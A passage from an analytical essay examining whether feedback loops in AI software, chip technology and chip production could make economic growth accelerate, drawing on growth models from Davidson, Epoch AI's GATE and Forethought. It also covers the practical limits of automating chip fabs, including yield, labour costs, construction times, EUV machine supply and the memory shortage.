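The rows that do measure production vary widely. Some products in chemicals and energy need ten doublings of output to halve in cost, and at that rate each doubling would raise the growth rate by only 7%. The chip production loop depends on both sectors, and its slowest-improving part would matter most. Suppose that half the cost of expansion is robots, which halve in cost with every doubling, and half is buildings, which take ten doublings. After five doublings the robots cost a thirty-second of what they did, but the total has fallen only to 37% because the buildings are still expensive. Buildings then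 make up almost all the cost, so acceleration is slow from that point on. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out this problem.

Manufacturers also accumulate practice faster with new products than with old ones. As of 2025 they had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so a few large factories could double the total several times over. Doubling the cumulative production of concrete or electric motors would take much longer. Early falls in robot prices could therefore be a misleading guide to how quickly the whole loop would speed up.

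Experience curves are a second reason to expect acceleration, but adding their effect to that of research would count some improvements twice. Companies do more research as their sales grow, and a curve of cost against production includes the results of that research. Falling costs can also cause production to grow, since a product that gets cheaper for some unrelated reason will sell in larger numbers.

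### Data from automated work

A machine may also get better at a job because it has more records of the job being done. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data as a by-product, the data make machines more productive, and more productive machines take over more tasks. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so whichever does it more cheaply gets the work.

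With a fixed stock of machines, automation in this economy eventually becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. If this share were inversely proportional to time, for example, and reached 10% after ten years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%. People keep these last tasks because machines can do them, but still too inefficiently to be worth using. Data from one task can help automate others, but this spreads automation unevenly. Sectors with a lot of data may automate early while the rest of the economy still depends on people.

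Farboodi and colleagues find that once the economy can also invest in more machines, output reaches infinity in finite time. This happens even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns, machines wear out quickly and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages stagnate in the long run.

In a simplified version of the model, machines already do every task and their productivity rises with the amount of data to the power 0.1, so doubling the data makes them 7% more productive. Data and machines both accumulate in proportion to output, so they double together. Each doubling of machines then raises the growth rate by 7%, and if the first takes a year, output in the model becomes infinite after about 15 years. Even a very weak benefit from data is enough to make growth accelerate, because every machine can use the same data at once and, in the model, data never wears out.

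The argument's weak point is its assumption that more data always help. A robot that already makes a perfect weld every time has nothing more to learn from welding, and if every task had such a ceiling, growth would settle at a steady rate. Old data may also stop being useful when factories change their equipment. The paper's mechanism does not depend on scientific discovery, but its result is a theorem about a model, and it does not estimate when or how quickly growth would accelerate.

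### The knife-edge objection

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that the results of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu follow trivially from a "knife edge" in the mathematics. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually bring growth down, but if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. A forecast that reverses with a tiny change in a number nobody can measure precisely would not deserve much trust.

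This is a fair criticism of steady exponential growth, which requires the exponents to sum to exactly 1. Davidson makes it himself, citing a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models can produce constant exponential growth only if some parameter takes one precise value. The AK model, with fixed technology and β equal to 1, is an example. Acceleration doesn't require a precise value, because with a return on research of 0.32, any β above 0.68 will produce it.

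Crossing the line also makes less difference over the first ten doublings than in the long run. In the table for different values of β, ten doublings take 13 years with β at 0.6, ten years at 0.68 and seven years at 0.8. In theory, the long-run futures of these economies range from stagnation to infinity, but each would have about a thousand times as much capital within 13 years. The first doubling time would matter more to people living through this growth than which side of the line their economy was on.

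Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one firm or industry imply increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help make hamburgers. A growing economy might therefore spread its research over more and more products. Davidson examines a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms dilute research in this way, so growth stays exponential without a knife-edge condition. He finds two of its implications hard to believe: the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. The model made him think steady growth only slightly more likely, which seems about right. The chip production loop is also less exposed to this problem than a consumer economy, because it can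 keep making a fairly narrow range of goods.

A stronger objection is that the return on research may not stay at 0.32. Hammond expects it to drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it fell to 0.1, growth would accelerate only if β exceeded 0.9, and even with β at 1, each doubling of capital would raise the growth rate by only 7%. The published estimate covers the United States from 1930 to 2015, when technology improved roughly fourfold on the figures above. Ten doublings of capital in the worked example require a ninefold improvement, and twenty require more than an eightyfold one, so the calculation soon goes beyond the range in which anyone has measured the return.

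Hammond cites evidence that the return on research may already have fallen. The economist Thomas Philippon finds that American productivity has risen in roughly equal absolute steps since about 1930, so each step is a smaller percentage of the total. If productivity rose fourfold in a straight line while research effort grew by 5.3% a year, the return on research would have dropped to about 0.17 by 2015, and acceleration would need a β above 0.83. Acceleration would still be possible at that return, but the return will keep falling if productivity continues to rise in a straight line.

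Erdil and Besiroglu accept that returns to research might decline with further progress. They think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because cheap AI workers could produce it without any new technology. Their argument supports fast growth, but growth would still stop accelerating once no research, practice or data could make the next machine easier to build.

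## How more chips lead to more AI workers and then to more chips

The AI systems that do research, manage firms and control robots all run on chips. A new chip factory therefore adds AI workers, both to look for better designs and to build things. This makes chips an unusual investment, because they expand both research and the capacity to copy existing designs.

### One turn of the loop

The economy invests some of its output in a chip factory, which makes chips that run AI workers. Their work raises output, and part of the increase pays for the next factory.

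*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that the world's stock of computing hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year through breakdowns and obsolescence. At that rate, a fab that makes a million chips a year can keep only about 3.3 million in service, because a year's losses then equal a year's production. The fab permanently raises the number of AI workers, but the economy has to keep adding fabs for that number to keep growing.

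The economy can use its chips to run AI systems (inference) or to train new ones. Training a system takes a lot of computation, but it happens once and produces a set of numbers that can be copied to as many chips as needed, so a trained system is non-rival, like a design. In GATE, running more copies adds workers to tasks that AI can already do, while training larger systems extends the range of tasks it can do.

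Extra running time can partly make up for less training. In one of GATE's examples, a system trained with 10³⁰ operations and allowed 100 times the usual running time can do as much as one trained with 10³¹. But beyond a few powers of ten, no amount of extra running time will make a small system do a hard task.

### More chips, better chips and better software

Suppose an economy has 100 chips and each can run one AI worker. With 200 chips, it can run 200 workers. If each chip also does twice as many operations, the economy can run 400. If better software then needs half as many operations for the same work, it can run 800, eight times the original number, because the three gains multiply. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for computing capacity adjusted for the quality of the software.

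The full eightfold gain takes time because a better design helps only the chips that fabs make afterwards, while better software improves every chip at once. If the economy keeps its 100 old chips and adds 100 of the new design, it can run 600 AI workers with the better software. It can run 800 once it has replaced the old chips with new ones.

Doubling the number of chips means making more copies, while the better design and software come from research. If AI does all the labour and the economy has no more buildings or equipment than before, eight times the AI work multiplies output by about 4.3 in a production function with exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital.

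### Three loops with different lags

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. The chip production loop covers everything from mining raw materials to running chip factories.

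| Loop | Main lag | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new system | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make a stock of new chips | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research is also mostly cognitive, but it is more varied, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than the rest of AI. Each feedback loop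 would keep running when the next one started.

The estimates of room for improvement are very rough. The software estimate starts from a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10²⁹ operations of training, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement, and the remaining ten-million-fold is a guess about how far software could go beyond the brain. Chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current approach. The millionfold figure requires chips that come close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information.

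Energy is the constraint on chip production. It leaves room for a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings, so an economy that doubled its chips every year would reach the limit in about 17 years. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would allow a further billionfold increase.

### Which loops would accelerate

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. A software loop can accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and whether the loop accelerates depends on how much further those researchers can improve the software.

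Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test: whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that they probably have. The 50% in the table is based on an estimate that doubling the cognitive effort in software research produces 1.2 doublings of software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, if extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software raises its growth rate by about 12%. At 0.4, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about two-thirds, and progress soon becomes very slow. The range includes both outcomes, so even odds seem reasonable.

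Chip technology has a much better record, with each doubling of research effort leading to about five doublings of computation per dollar. Forethought expects a lower return in future, partly because past research effort included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, and AI would initially add only to the thinking. The return would have to fall by more than four-fifths to drop below one.

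The 80% for chip production is only the chance that growth speeds up at all, and it covers both copying and some research. Copying alone gives steady growth, which is exactly the dividing line between slowing and accelerating growth. Forethought expects growth to accelerate because robots would probably improve robot technology at least a little, and because innovation has in the past more than made up for scarcer raw materials.

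Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops running together, and at about 90% with all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and they depend heavily on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains them at greater length, but it gives only qualitative reasons and relies on mathematical work that had not yet appeared.

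### If software progress fizzles out

Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers improves software by only half a doubling. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software would take twice as long as the one before, so progress from the software loop would keep slowing.

Suppose new fabs double the number of chips every year. If software efficiency also doubles each year, the economy has four times as many AI researchers after a year, which is two doublings. Each doubling of researchers produces half a doubling of software efficiency, so two doublings are just enough to double it again. Software efficiency can therefore keep doubling every year, and the amount of AI work quadruples annually, even though software research could not sustain this growth without more chips.

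In general, if r is the number of software doublings from each doubling of researchers, and r is below 1:

growth of AI work = growth of chips / (1 − r)

With r at 0.8, AI work grows five times as fast as the number of chips. A software loop that falls just short of sustaining itself therefore makes chip production much more valuable. Growth is steady here because the example fixes the rate at which the economy builds fabs. It would accelerate if the additional AI workers could build fabs faster.

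Forethought describes two scenarios in which chip production matters for this reason. In one, neither software nor chip technology can sustain acceleration. AI progresses at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, because fabs take years to build, but eventually doubles within months. In the other, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops start from there. In a third scenario, software improves a millionfold or more, and AI systems find faster ways to build fabs before the software gains run out, so the chip loops start quickly. In the first two scenarios, very capable AI would arrive only after a long industrial expansion, and Forethought notes that few people have planned for that.

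### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combined several of these links in one simulation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could take over all of them. In his model the answer depends mainly on the effective compute used to train the largest AI system:

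effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as training AI to do a fifth of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

At each step, the simulation works out which tasks AI can do and assigns AI systems to research and production. It then calculates how much this speeds up progress in software and chips and growth in world output. Higher output pays for larger training runs, which automate more tasks.

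In the full model, getting from 20% to 100% takes about five years with AI's help and would take about 12 without it. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Five years before full cognitive automation, the median time for gross world product to double is 8.4 years, and it falls to 0.7 years in the final year. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because firms in the model start using each new AI system immediately.

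The model represents physical work as equipment. Machines do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over, so as AI systems multiply, they eventually run short of equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold. The chips needed for experiments limit software research in the same way. The model counts the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe, as cognitive work, but it has no separate stock of robots.

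Davidson's model also takes much of the growth in chip production as given. He guesses that world spending on computation will double about every three years once companies and governments recognise AI's potential. He bases this on past chip sales, the time needed to build a fab and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Growth in the economy adds to that rate, but the model does not derive it from what robots could build. The model is therefore a better guide to the software and chip technology loops than to the production loop.

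Davidson also expected computation per dollar to double about every three years at first, so the two trends together would double the computing capacity bought each year in about 18 months. Growth has been faster so far, with the total stock of AI computing capacity doubling every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026). The comparison needs some caution, because AI chips can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output.

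### GATE's treatment of investment

*GATE* calculates how much the economy invests instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, computing hardware, other equipment, and research into hardware and software, aiming to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. More computing capacity automates more tasks, which raises output and makes further investment worthwhile.

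In the model, the number of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train it. Below one threshold, AI does only the tasks it does today, and above a higher one it does all of them. Between the two, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of additional tasks. If the thresholds are 10,000-fold apart, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

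Rapid expansion costs more in GATE because fabs take about two years to build and their equipment is hard to produce in larger numbers. The cost rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. With an exponent of 3, and the other parameter in the formula set to 1 for simplicity, the price of each new chip relative to its normal price is:

price = ((1 + x)³ − 1) / 3x

Here x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Adding 30% raises the price of new chips by a third. Doubling the stock in a year makes them 2.3 times as expensive, and quadrupling it makes them seven times as expensive. GATE therefore represents the construction lag as a higher price. This captures the incentive to spread out investment, but a real fab takes time to build however much its owner pays.

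GATE does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. In the model, AI with enough training can lay pipes as well as write contracts, with no separate stage in which robots have to catch up. Davidson's model has the opposite problem, since AI can never take over the tasks he assigns to equipment. Neither model tracks a growing population of robots, so neither can show how soon machines could build a fab without people.

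Epoch AI designed GATE to compare scenarios, so its results depend on the settings users choose. Growth can accelerate as AI takes over more tasks, but several limits eventually slow it. Hardware and software progress slows as each approaches a ceiling, and users can add a further limit by including a fixed input such as land. Heat caps total computing capacity at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, assuming the most efficient conventional chips possible and 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. By GATE's figures, that would equal about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for every person alive, so heat would not be an obstacle for a long time.

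### When research sectors feed one another

Better software and better chips each speed up research on the other. Both make AI workers cheaper for the rest of the economy, which then has more output to spend on research and chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, the paper behind the *Supercharging* column, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for these feedbacks to accelerate. The condition depends on labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

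A simplified version uses only figures given so far. It assumes that AI does the same share of tasks in every sector and that the number of AI workers doubles. The table gives the resulting improvements, measured in doublings.

| What improves | If AI does every task | If AI does 13% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Computation per dollar | 5.00 | 0.65 |
| Software | 1.20 | 0.16 |
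| Total | 7.66 | 1.00 |

The figure for output combines exponents of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on equipment with a return of 0.32 on general research, and it allows equipment to grow in step with output. The number of AI workers an economy can afford is proportional to the product of output, computation per dollar and software, so the doublings of these three add up. If each doubling of AI workers leads to more than one doubling in total, growth accelerates. This happens once AI does more than 1/7.66, or 13%, of the tasks.

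Davidson and colleagues also arrive at 13%. The match is partly luck, because the two models differ in how much hardware research matters. In theirs, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on acceleration as automating one in the production of goods and services. In the simplified version, it does five times as much. Both calculations rely heavily on chips continuing to improve. If computation per dollar stopped rising, the threshold in the simplified version would rise to 38%, and if software also stopped improving, it would rise to 69%.

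The feedback can also sustain a software loop that would otherwise die out. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. If software's return were 0.8 instead of 1.2, software alone would fall short of the one doubling needed. Automation elsewhere adds 0.32, bringing the total to 1.12. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues with the same degree of automation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, output reaches infinity within six years.

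Davidson and colleagues point out that near the threshold, when AI does about 13% of the world's work, acceleration could take many decades to build up. The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck, and growth accelerates only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, so the six-year figure illustrates how strong the feedback could be and is not a forecast.

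The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different problem, the time each turn of the loop takes. He argues that models borrowed from economics make it look too easy for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. If every turn took at least two years, at most ten would fit into twenty years. Each could bring a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth could be faster than exponential, but output would still be finite at every date. AI workers could shorten each turn by building and equipping fabs more quickly, if machines can do the physical work.

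## What it would take to automate a chip factory and its suppliers

Machines already do most of the repetitive physical work inside a modern fab. People do the less regular work of servicing the machines, finding out why a batch of chips has failed, adjusting the process, installing new equipment and constructing the building. People also do much of the work at the companies that supply the equipment. The chip production loop can run without human labour only when machines do all of this work, and the fab may be easier to automate than its suppliers.

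### How a fab makes a chip

A fab starts with wafers, discs of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Specialist suppliers grow the silicon as a large crystal, saw it into slices and polish them. The fab builds circuits on each wafer in layers. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film, another projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating (lithography), and a third etches away the material the pattern leaves uncovered. Other machines fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, heat the wafer, clean it and polish it flat. The process takes hundreds of tightly controlled steps, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*. Testing, cutting and packaging follow, often at a separate plant.

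| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer preparation | Grow, slice, polish and clean the silicon | Service the equipment, unpack deliveries |
| Lithography | Align the wafer and project the pattern | Service the light source and optics, correct alignment errors |
| Deposition | Coat the wafer inside a sealed chamber | Clean the chamber, replace parts, adjust the recipe |
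| Etching | Remove exposed material with reactive gases or liquids | Replace parts that the process wears away |
| Inspection | Measure layers and scan for defects | Trace unfamiliar defects to their cause |
| Packaging | Cut, stack and connect chips | Set up lines for new products, clear faults |

Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers in sealed boxes from one machine to the next. But people still unpack products and move materials between floors, and workers in some older fabs push wafer boxes on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*.

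Because so much of the handling is automated, most of the people a new fab needs are engineers and technicians rather than machine operators. McKinsey and SEMI expect these two groups to make up more than nine-tenths of the extra workers that American chip plants will need by 2030. An AI system in a data centre could take over an engineer's cognitive work, such as studying sensor readings to find a fault, before any robot could replace the faulty part. Technicians' jobs involve more manual work.

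Reliability is unusually important because the process is so long. If a wafer passes through 500 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of leaving it undamaged, only 61% of wafers survive, compared with 95% if the chance is 99.99%. A robot that spoiled one wafer in a thousand at each step would be too unreliable to handle wafers, though it could still do well at jobs further from them, such as delivering spare parts.

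### Robots in fabs, planned and tested

Samsung has set out some of the most detailed plans for replacing the remaining manual work. In March 2026 one of its vice-presidents showed a video of these plans at an Nvidia conference. In the video, as described in 아시아경제's *삼성, 휴머노이드 투입한 '자율형 팹' 선언* (2026), a wheeled robot brings a part to a machine that has shown signs of a fault, and a waiting humanoid takes the part and inspects the machine. AI software analyses production data and diagnoses the problem. The vice-president said the system would restore production in about a third of the time.

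Samsung then formed a team on 1 September to develop and deploy robots for its fabs. The likely first target is equipment maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers now do, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the team to start with preventive maintenance, the routine servicing that keeps machines from failing.

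The work was still at an early stage in September, with engineers mapping routes for the robots, setting aside work areas and deciding how to store parts. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs suit robots better than unstructured places because the routes and equipment are known in advance. But parts sit in different places in different machines, and each machine has its own maintenance procedure, so Samsung has to standardise the procedures before robots can follow them.

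By late November Samsung planned to choose outside robot firms before the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028, according to 이 (2026), *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, an article in Korea's Electronic Times. Samsung and SK Hynix, the largest maker of the memory used with AI chips, both aim to have autonomous fabs by 2030. If the first robots arrive in 2028, Samsung will have two years to reach that goal. "Autonomous" may mean a fab with few people rather than none.

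Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron are also discussing common standards for batteries and charging stations, so that a fab can run robots from several manufacturers without a separate charger for each. This suggests that they expect to buy more than a handful of robots. They have not yet agreed which parts to standardise.

Much less has been reported about results. In 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research launched Dextro, a maintenance robot that installs, fastens and cleans parts that wear out. It works alongside technicians on a limited set of repetitive jobs. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, notes that the available information on Samsung's robots includes no task times, no record of how often people have to intervene, and no comparison between humanoids and existing equipment that does the same work. The 2030 target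 remains only a statement of intent until a chipmaker publishes these figures, which would show whether a robot can replace a technician.

### Learning to make chips that work

A fab that runs without breakdowns can still produce mostly scrap. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it depends on how many defects there are and how large each chip is. A simple textbook formula assumes that defects fall at random and that any defect ruins a chip:

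yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With one defect for every ten square centimetres, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90%, while a chip of eight square centimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100, has a yield of 45%. If engineers halve the number of defects, the large chip's yield rises to 67%, so the fab makes about 50% more working chips from the same wafers and machines. Real AI chips have somewhat higher yields than the formula predicts, because designers include spare circuits that can replace damaged ones.

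Yield learning is a source of increasing returns in an industry that otherwise grows by copying, because once a better recipe is found, every fab can use it.

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, says in its annual report for 2025 that research at its individual fabs concentrates on improving manufacturing processes. Its newest generation of chips, which it calls 2-nanometre, reached the yield enhancement stage of development in 2025, the year volume production began. TSMC keeps much of what it learns to itself. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company gave awards for 3,858 of them. Many of the rest are probably minor, but the total gives some idea of how much of the knowledge needed to run a fab is not in any textbook or patent.

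AI systems could learn from such records, and from every machine's measurements, if the company gave them access. They would still have to wait for experiments. A leading-edge wafer typically spends about three months in the fab, so a change that affects the whole process can go through only about four rounds of testing a year. Engineers shorten the wait by testing a few steps at a time, and better simulation would reduce the number of wafers they need. More AI workers could run more experiments at once, but each wafer would take just as long unless they changed the process.

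Starting a new plant also takes time after the building is ready. SK Hynix plans to open the cleanroom of a plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028 and begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). That leaves roughly a year to install equipment, test it and increase output. The plant will package memory chips, and a fab that makes them from bare wafers would probably need longer because it has many more steps to get right.

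### What removing the staff would save

TSMC's accounts can be used to estimate how much an unstaffed fab would save. Its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* put the cost of producing what it sold in 2025 at NT$1,528 billion, or about $49 billion. Pay and benefits for the employees involved made up 15% of that. Depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment, made up 42%. The remaining 43% included materials, electricity and outside services.

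Two other estimates put labour's share lower still.

| | TSMC's accounts, 2025 | McKinsey Global Institute's model fab | TechInsights' model of TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All TSMC's production | An older type of chip, made in Taiwan | Processing a wafer |
| Equipment | 42%, including buildings | About 35%, plus 10–15% for construction | Well over two-thirds |
| Materials | Part of the remaining 43% | 25% | No figure |
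| Labour | 15% | Under 10% | Under 2% |

TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) draws on a commercial model that the firm sells to chip buyers, and it gives no breakdown of which staff the 2% includes. TSMC's own figure is safer for estimating how much human work a chip company relies on. High profits raise that figure, since profit-sharing bonuses made up about a quarter of all staff costs in 2025. But it leaves out some people who work in the fab, because the accounts list contractors who service machines under purchased services.

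If machines replaced every employee included in that 15% and cost nothing to run, TSMC's production costs would fall by 15%. That is only 6% of revenue, because TSMC sells its chips for about two and a half times what they cost to make. So the financial benefit of removing people from a fab is modest.

By the same figures, a chipmaker could afford expensive robots. If they cost twice as much as the people they replaced, production costs would rise by only 15%, which a company short of staff might accept. The work is still important despite its small share of costs, because a fab soon stops if nobody repairs its machines.

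Most of the labour that goes into a chip is further back in the supply chain. When TSMC buys a machine, the price covers the maker's wages and profits, as well as payments to the maker's own suppliers, who pay wages too. If between 50 and 70 cents of every dollar TSMC spends on equipment, materials and services eventually becomes wages, labour accounts for between 58% and 75% of the cost of making chips, compared with 15% for TSMC's own workers alone. The range is only an illustration, but any plausible figure would still put most of the labour outside the fab.

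Labour costs affect where companies build. In McKinsey Global Institute's model, a wafer costs around $3,000 in Taiwan, including less than $300 for labour, yet labour explains about half of the cost difference between Taiwan and the United States. Equipment and materials cost much the same everywhere, so differences in wages and productivity account for much of the gap. If robots did the work, the costs of fabs in Arizona and Taiwan would be closer. TechInsights estimates that the difference for TSMC's wafers is already less than 10%.

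### Putting up the building

A fab's building must keep out vibration and dust and supply the machines with very pure water, gases and steady power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a Georgetown University policy paper, reports that the building accounts for 20% to 40% of the capital cost of a new fab. Some estimates put a modern fab's water use at about five million gallons a day. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes.

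VerWey compared the construction start and production dates of 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average time between the two was 682 days, not counting permits and preparation before construction.

| Region | Days from start of construction to production, 1990–2020 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | – |
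| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | – |

The American figure for the last decade is based on only 22 fabs, but more recent estimates also show that fabs take longer to build in the United States. McKinsey Global Institute finds that fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually begin production 12 to 16 months after construction starts, while those in Europe and the United States typically need 24. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts the American time at 38 months, about double the time in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The start and end points differ slightly between these figures, so the ratio between countries is more informative than the number of months.

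Exyte says Taiwan builds fabs quickly mainly because permits come through faster, crews work around the clock, and experienced builders need fewer detailed drawings. Robots would not speed up permits, but they could work at night anywhere, and once one robot had learned how to build a fab, every other robot could have the same experience.

Taiwanese crews already work day and night and still need a year or more to build a fab. To get far below that, robots would have to do each job faster, do more jobs at once, or prefabricate more of the building. McKinsey Global Institute describes fab construction as highly modular, which should help. Some waiting would remain, because concrete needs time to harden and a cleanroom needs testing before it can hold wafers.

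Fast growth would also make construction a much larger part of the industry's work. If a fab lasts 20 years, an industry of constant size replaces 5% of its fabs each year. An industry growing by 30% a year has to build 35%, or seven times as many. Each fab would need the same number of people or machines to run it, but builders, equipment installers and toolmakers would have seven times as much work for each fab in operation. This is already happening to a lesser degree at TSMC, which in 2025 paid NT$1,272 billion for new buildings and equipment, nearly twice its depreciation and more than three times its total staff costs.

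Unstaffed fabs would therefore do little to speed up the loop if people still had to build and equip them.

### The machine that prints the smallest circuits

The most advanced chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The light they use has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, far shorter than that of visible light, so it can print much finer patterns. A powerful laser hits about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second, turning each one into a plasma that emits this light. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

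The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors. It polishes each one to a shape accurate to well under a nanometre, measures it, corrects it, and coats it with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, which together reflect the light. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser. ASML combines these parts with a light source and with stages that move the wafer, tests the finished machine, and takes it apart for delivery. VerWey notes that, according to ASML, one system fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML's engineers then rebuild and calibrate the machine inside the customer's fab.

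ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year, which makes the work of building them hard to automate today. A robot on a car assembly line can repeat the same movement thousands of times a week, so programming it adds little to the cost of each car. When a factory completes only about one machine a week, training a technician is often cheaper than designing a robot cell. Low volumes also give an AI system few examples to learn from. General-purpose robots that could follow written instructions would make this work easier to automate, and a large increase in orders would make dedicated automation worthwhile.

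The low output of EUV machines also limits how fast leading-edge chip production can expand. If, for illustration, 300 machines were in use worldwide, 50 were added each year and none wore out, the stock would take six years to double. To double it in two years at a steady growth rate, ASML would have to make about 124 machines in the first year and 176 in the second. Zeiss would have to increase its output of mirrors beforehand, and for that it would need more polishing and measuring equipment, some of which takes a long time to make. Each supplier adds a further delay unless it expands before orders arrive.

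Chipmakers can also get more out of the machines they have. TSMC reports that in 2025 its researchers used EUV machines more efficiently, lined up layers more accurately, and developed new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and new films to protect them. If every machine in the example printed 10% more good wafers, that would be equivalent to adding 30 machines, well over half the number made in a year.

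A robot economy might not need EUV for most of its chips. Simple chips made with older equipment control appliances and motors, and McKinsey Global Institute points out that chips a few generations behind the frontier have many more manufacturers and a deeper pool of equipment and expertise. AI systems could run on such chips too, but they would need more silicon and electricity for the same amount of computation. So although EUV machines come from a single supplier, they are less of an absolute barrier than they might seem. An economy short of these machines would get less compute from each fab it built, which would slow the loop.

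### The memory shortage

The current shortage of memory chips shows how slowly chip production can respond to demand. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips vertically so that data can move faster. SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026, and in August its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030. The company still held this view in late October, when *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported its record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion.

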